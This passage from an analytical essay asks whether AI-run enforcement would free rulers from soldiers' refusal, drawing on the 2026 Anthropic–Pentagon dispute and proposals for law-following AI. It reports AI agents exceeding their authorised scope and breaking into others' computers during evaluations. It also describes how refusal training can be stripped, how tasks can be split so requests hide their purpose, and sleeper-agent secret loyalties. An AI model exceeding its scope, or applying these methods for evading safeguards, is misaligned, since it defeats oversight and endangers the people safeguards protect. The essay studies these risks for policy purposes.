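| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | None | 50% |
| 0.8 | None | None |

If refusers are willing to fight, machines must supply 80 per cent of the ruler's capacity before he can ignore his human enforcers. Mutiny therefore remains effective much longer than shirking or staying in barracks.

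Mutineers would lose an advantage they have now. Loyal units sometimes hold back when they might have to fight other soldiers, as some did in Ukraine in 2004. Machines would attack if the ruler ordered it, so the mutineers would have to defeat them.

### What could still bring down a ruler with obedient machines

The nearest historical equivalents to perfect obedience are the thirteen of the forty endgames in which the army repressed the protests and mostly held together. Seven of those thirteen rulers were still out of office within a year. Perfectly obedient machines would probably protect a ruler better than those armies did, because some of the colleagues who removed these rulers may have feared that soldiers would refuse to shoot the next time. The cases still show that a ruler can lose office for reasons other than refusal.

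The table lists some of these reasons and the further condition that would have to hold before machines could protect him from each.

| Cause of the ruler's fall | Example | What he would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by colleagues | Gomułka in 1970, Honecker in 1989 | Machines that obey him personally, whoever holds his office |
| Strikes | The Shah in 1979 | Machines that can do the strikers' work |
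| Lost revenue | Bashir in 2019 | Income that does not depend on workers or foreign backers |
| Foreign force | Saddam Hussein in 2003 | Machines that can defeat a foreign army |
| Defeat at an election | Ratsiraka in 1993 | Willingness to ignore the result |

Several of these rulers faced more than one kind of pressure at once. Machine enforcers would have removed only part of it, though in some cases that might have been enough to keep the ruler in power.

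Whether colleagues can still remove a ruler depends on whom the machines obey. If they obey whoever is party leader, a vote in the Politburo transfers them to his successor, and the fallen leader has no more power than Gomułka had after his removal. If they obey one man whatever his office, he can order them to arrest the colleagues who voted against him. Davidson and colleagues warn of such singular loyalty. If the ruler's colleagues understood the danger, they would have good reason to remove him before he gained such control.

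Strikes would still work if the ruler had automated only his enforcers. Machine enforcers could guard an oil refinery and kill people who refused to work there, but they couldn't run it. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that handed back power because dissatisfied people in other parts of society no longer wanted to cooperate. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could make such cooperation unnecessary. That would require a much larger change than automating the police, since the ruler would also have to replace engineers, dockers, lorry drivers and tax officials.

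Soldiers whose pay is late may refuse to shoot. Machines would not refuse orders over missed pay, but they would still need fuel, ammunition and spare parts, so lost revenue could weaken an automated force too. A ruler under foreign sanctions, for example, might find it increasingly hard to keep his machines running.

Obedient machines might protect a regime better than they protect its ruler. If colleagues remove the ruler and the machines obey whoever holds the office, the next leader inherits them and can use them against the same crowd. Democratic transitions have followed shifts in security forces' loyalty much more often than they have followed repression. If the army could no longer change sides, a country might still replace its leader after mass protests, as Poland did in 1970, but the protesters would have less chance of changing how the country was governed.

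## Who could still refuse when machines enforce

Real machines don't always carry out orders. They also depend on the commanders who direct them, the programmers who train and update them, the maintainers who repair them, and the suppliers of their chips, electricity and AI models. Any of these people could refuse to help a ruler. A company could refuse to sell to him, and a developer could build a machine to reject some orders.

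### Operators compared with an army

No country has a largely automated force, so the comparison in this table is a judgement.

| | Soldiers and police | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Perhaps hundreds or a few thousand |
| Ties to the crowd | Often from the same towns and families | Weak among hand-picked commanders, stronger among engineers, absent among foreign suppliers |
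| Replacement | Easy one at a time, hard all at once | Hard for rare skills, easy if another supplier will sell |
| Watching | Hard, since a man can aim high or go slowly | Easier, since computers can log commands, but few people can tell sabotage from a genuine fault |

A programmer who dislikes his orders can leave a bug unfixed, and only another expert could tell that he did it on purpose. This kind of shirking may be even harder to punish in software than in policing.

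A small staff is easier to pay well and to pick for loyalty, and it may now need fewer experts. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* notes that linguists and analysts used to be so scarce that agencies had to choose whom to watch. AI lets agencies watch more people, and it also removes some of the staff who could have refused.

An irreplaceable specialist, on the other hand, does not need anyone else to refuse with him. In the earlier worked example, a soldier who was certain that repression would succeed refused only if his moral distress exceeded the reward and penalty combined, which came to 5. If an operator's refusal would stop the crackdown and bring down the ruler before he could punish anyone, the operator faces no penalty and refuses whenever his distress exceeds the reward of 1. At a distress of 2, the operator therefore refuses while the soldier obeys. The ruler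 could win the operator back by tripling his reward, which is affordable for ten people but much less so for 100,000.

The ruler can also train stand-ins. Suppose he has ten essential posts, and each person who could fill one decides independently whether to refuse. The table gives the chance that at least one post has nobody willing to do the job.

| Stand-ins for each post | If one person in five would refuse | If one in fifty would refuse |
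|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 18% |
| One | 34% | 0.4% |
| Two | 8% | Under 0.01% |

If an army has 100 units but needs only 60, and each unit independently has a one in five chance of refusing, the chance that too few will obey is below one in 100,000. Ten irreplaceable specialists are a much greater danger to the ruler, because the operation fails if any one of them refuses. Real soldiers watch each other, however, so their refusals can spread.

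Past refusals by technical staff suggest that governments can often find others to do the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies continued the work. In Egypt in January 2011, telephone companies complied when Mubarak's government ordered them to suspend service. Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to do so.

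Operators probably have the most power early in automation, when few people understand the machines and the ruler has not yet trained replacements. He can fix this weakness during quiet years, but he may have only days once a mass protest begins.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, refused the US government's terms over two uses that matter for repression, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and its terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited both uses. In the autumn of 2025 the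 department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. He also called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. American law already lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He supported lawful surveillance of foreigners, so this limit would give people outside the United States little protection.

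Two days before the statement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. Anthropic did not agree, and on the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company, and the department formally designated it a supply-chain risk in early March.

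In January, Hegseth had instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. On the day he cut ties with the company, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his judgement warrants some caution.

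Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google took its side. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) describes an open letter in which they supported Anthropic's limits and urged their own leaders to refuse the Department of War's demands. Employees of both companies also filed a court brief, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They criticised the policy but kept working, so they resemble the retired Chinese generals who signed a letter in 1989 more than soldiers who stay in barracks.

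### Two courts and a replaceable supplier

Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but said the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

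The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits.

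Letting companies set such limits raises a democratic objection. Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters also can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. This objection is much weaker when voters and courts can no longer control a ruler, which is when refusal matters most.

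Anthropic could not withdraw a model that the military already had, although it could refuse to sign a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. Only the contract limited military use. A company has more control when customers use a model through the company's own servers. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

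A supplier's refusal can therefore leave a government more time to find a replacement than a soldier's does. The pilots over Manila in 1986 refused during the attack, when Marcos had no time to find others. Anthropic refused during a contract negotiation, and the Pentagon had six months to replace its product. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University noted reports that the military was meanwhile relying extensively on Claude in its war with Iran. A ruler who already has a working copy of a model could use it throughout a crisis, even if its developer objected.

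The dispute is also an unusually favourable case for corporate refusal. Anthropic had other customers and could challenge the government in court, and no president was using its model against a crowd. In a country without independent courts, a threat like Hegseth's would probably have forced the company to comply.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If companies cannot control a model after delivery, they could try to build refusal into it, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents, systems that can do computer tasks as well as an expert, should serve the people who direct them only within the law. In government and other high-stakes settings, an agent should refuse any order that would break core parts of constitutional or criminal law. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever controls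 them.

Older proposals for law-following AI required programmers to translate laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies. Where machines replace soldiers, their proposal would restore the check that now exists when a soldier decides whether to shoot.

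Anthropic made a similar argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave and which it uses in training. Like Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people whose cooperation seizures of power have needed in the past. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures require. Claude should refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

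Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave, but doesn't prove that Claude would behave that way. It also covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The Pentagon used a separate family called Claude Gov, so a ruler's version might not have the same ethical limits as the public one.

### Who decides what is unlawful

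A ruler facing mass protest can often make repression legal by declaring an emergency. The law allowed the army's deployment in three of the seven cases of military disobedience that Pion-Berlin and colleagues studied. A machine that checked only whether the deployment was legal would have obeyed in all three. A machine that also treated shooting peaceful people as unlawful in itself might have refused, but someone would have to write that rule and keep the ruler from changing it.

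The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow only lawful uses, so its demand is formally compatible with law-following AI. The difficulty is that someone must judge whether an order is legal when it arrives. If the machine defers to the ruler's lawyers, its ability to refuse does little to constrain the ruler. If it makes its own judgment, the outcome depends on how its developer trained it.

Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which engineers at an AI company want its system to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones. Managers decide that this would hurt productivity, so the system refuses only illegal instructions, and it later follows legal ones that help prepare a coup.

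To avoid this problem, Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to consider legitimacy as well as law: whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold him to account, and whether he is acting openly. If the law changes or fails to protect checks and balances, Claude may also consider their purpose. A ruler would find this standard harder to satisfy by decree. But it gives a private company great influence over what counts as legitimate, and a model could apply such broad questions wrongly.

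### Training the refusal away

Someone with a copy of a model can often remove its refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in each of 13 open chat models depended on one pattern in the model's internal activity. When the researchers erased that pattern, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a government has far more money and expertise than either team needed.

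A ruler could also use a model that would not refuse his orders, since some developers publish models that anyone can download and change. A single developer that built its model to refuse would stop him only if the alternatives were much worse or other developers did the same.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to decline a task openly, but not to use deception, sabotage or escape to resist correction or retraining. This is sensible if the model's judgement might be wrong, because a machine that defended its good refusals against retraining would also defend its mistaken ones. But it means that the machine can refuse orders without being able to mutiny, and whoever controls the training can replace it with a more obedient version.

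Davidson and colleagues suggest several ways to make such refusals last. They want outside groups to test whether a model keeps to its published rules, and security strong enough to stop even a company's own executives from accessing versions without safeguards. They also want AI systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a hidden loyalty in another system. These measures depend on a company or government that still accepts outside checks. A ruler who already controlled both the company and the government could remove most of the measures.

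### What refusals look like in practice

There is little evidence on whether current models would refuse to help with repression, and the refusals described in the Anthropic litigation do little to settle the question. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to enable the use. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on a conservative site, reports that the appeal record describes other refusals, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence.

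These refusals look more like false alarms than defection. A model that won't summarise an intercepted message because the message mentions a killing is reacting to the words, and it might still help identify a protester if asked politely. To test whether it would defect, someone would have to give it pairs of orders that differ mainly in purpose, such as finding a lost child in a crowd and finding a strike leader.

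A ruler could also divide the work so that no single request looks repressive. One model could match faces to names, another could look up addresses and a third could plan driving routes, without any of their inputs mentioning that the police were about to arrest the people at those addresses. Soldiers facing a crowd can see what they are part of, but a model may have only the information its operator gives it.

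### Why a ruler may distrust his machines

A ruler may have good reason to doubt that machines will obey. At the hearing in May, one of the two judges who later sided with the Pentagon called Claude "a fundamental black box", and the other worried that it was unpredictable. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was not inherently riskier than any other such model, so changing suppliers would not remove the problem.

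In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had exceeded their authorized scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers during security evaluations. The agents were not refusing tasks on anyone's behalf, and an enforcer that exceeded its orders in the same way might attack people whom the ruler wanted to leave alone.

Davidson and colleagues describe a more deliberate danger, in which a programmer or company head could give machines a secret loyalty that passes security tests and takes effect only later. Researchers have built small-scale "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. A ruler with such machines would face the same risk the Abbasid caliphs faced with their Turkish guard. He could build his own models, but then he would depend on the programmers who built them.

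A single fault could also stop every machine that uses the same model. If machines supplied half of a ruler's enforcement capacity and he needed 60 per cent of the total, he would fail during such a fault even if every human enforcer obeyed. Using several suppliers would reduce this risk. Davidson and colleagues recommend it for a different reason, which is to make it harder for one person to stage a coup. It would also resemble counterbalancing, because the ruler would have more groups of operators to pay and watch.

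Machines have a large advantage over soldiers because a ruler can test them in secret. He could simulate an order to fire thousands of times, while asking soldiers whether they would obey one might start a rumour of mutiny. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model on prompts that mimic real tasks before they approve it, and a deployed model does not change on its own. A ruler could therefore find many ordinary refusals in advance, but he would be less likely to find a well-hidden loyalty or a fault that appears only in conditions he did not think to simulate.

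*Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that authoritarian states will be unable to control autonomous systems, partly by comparing these systems to market crashes and pollution, which even the most autocratic government cannot keep outside its borders. The more a state relies on autonomous systems for basic functions, the less able it becomes to govern them. As an example of systems that states may be unable to reach, the article cites research on AI agents that run on decentralised computer networks and control their own funds.

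The argument is mostly legal theory and includes no documented case of an authoritarian government losing control this way. Rulers can also keep critical systems on their own computers, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The warning is more persuasive for a government that automates quickly and dismisses the people who could take over when something fails. Even then, power might pass to a company, a rival officer or a system that nobody controls, and none of these would necessarily spare the protesters.

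| | Malfunction | Refusal on the public's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| What causes it | A fault, an attack by hackers or a misread instruction | An order to do something unlawful or illegitimate |
| Effect on violence | Could prevent it or start it | Prevents the machine's part in it |
| Whether protesters can rely on it | No | Only if outsiders have tested it and the ruler has not removed it |

Unreliable machines could still restrain a cautious ruler, because he may not give an order if he doubts the result. But crowds grow partly because people expect the security forces not to shoot. Protesters could plan around a machine's refusal to shoot if its developer had published that rule and others had tested it, but they could not plan around a software fault. The ruler could also read about the rule and would buy a different machine if he could. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments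 to require safeguards through procurement rules and legislation before any leader has a reason to remove them.
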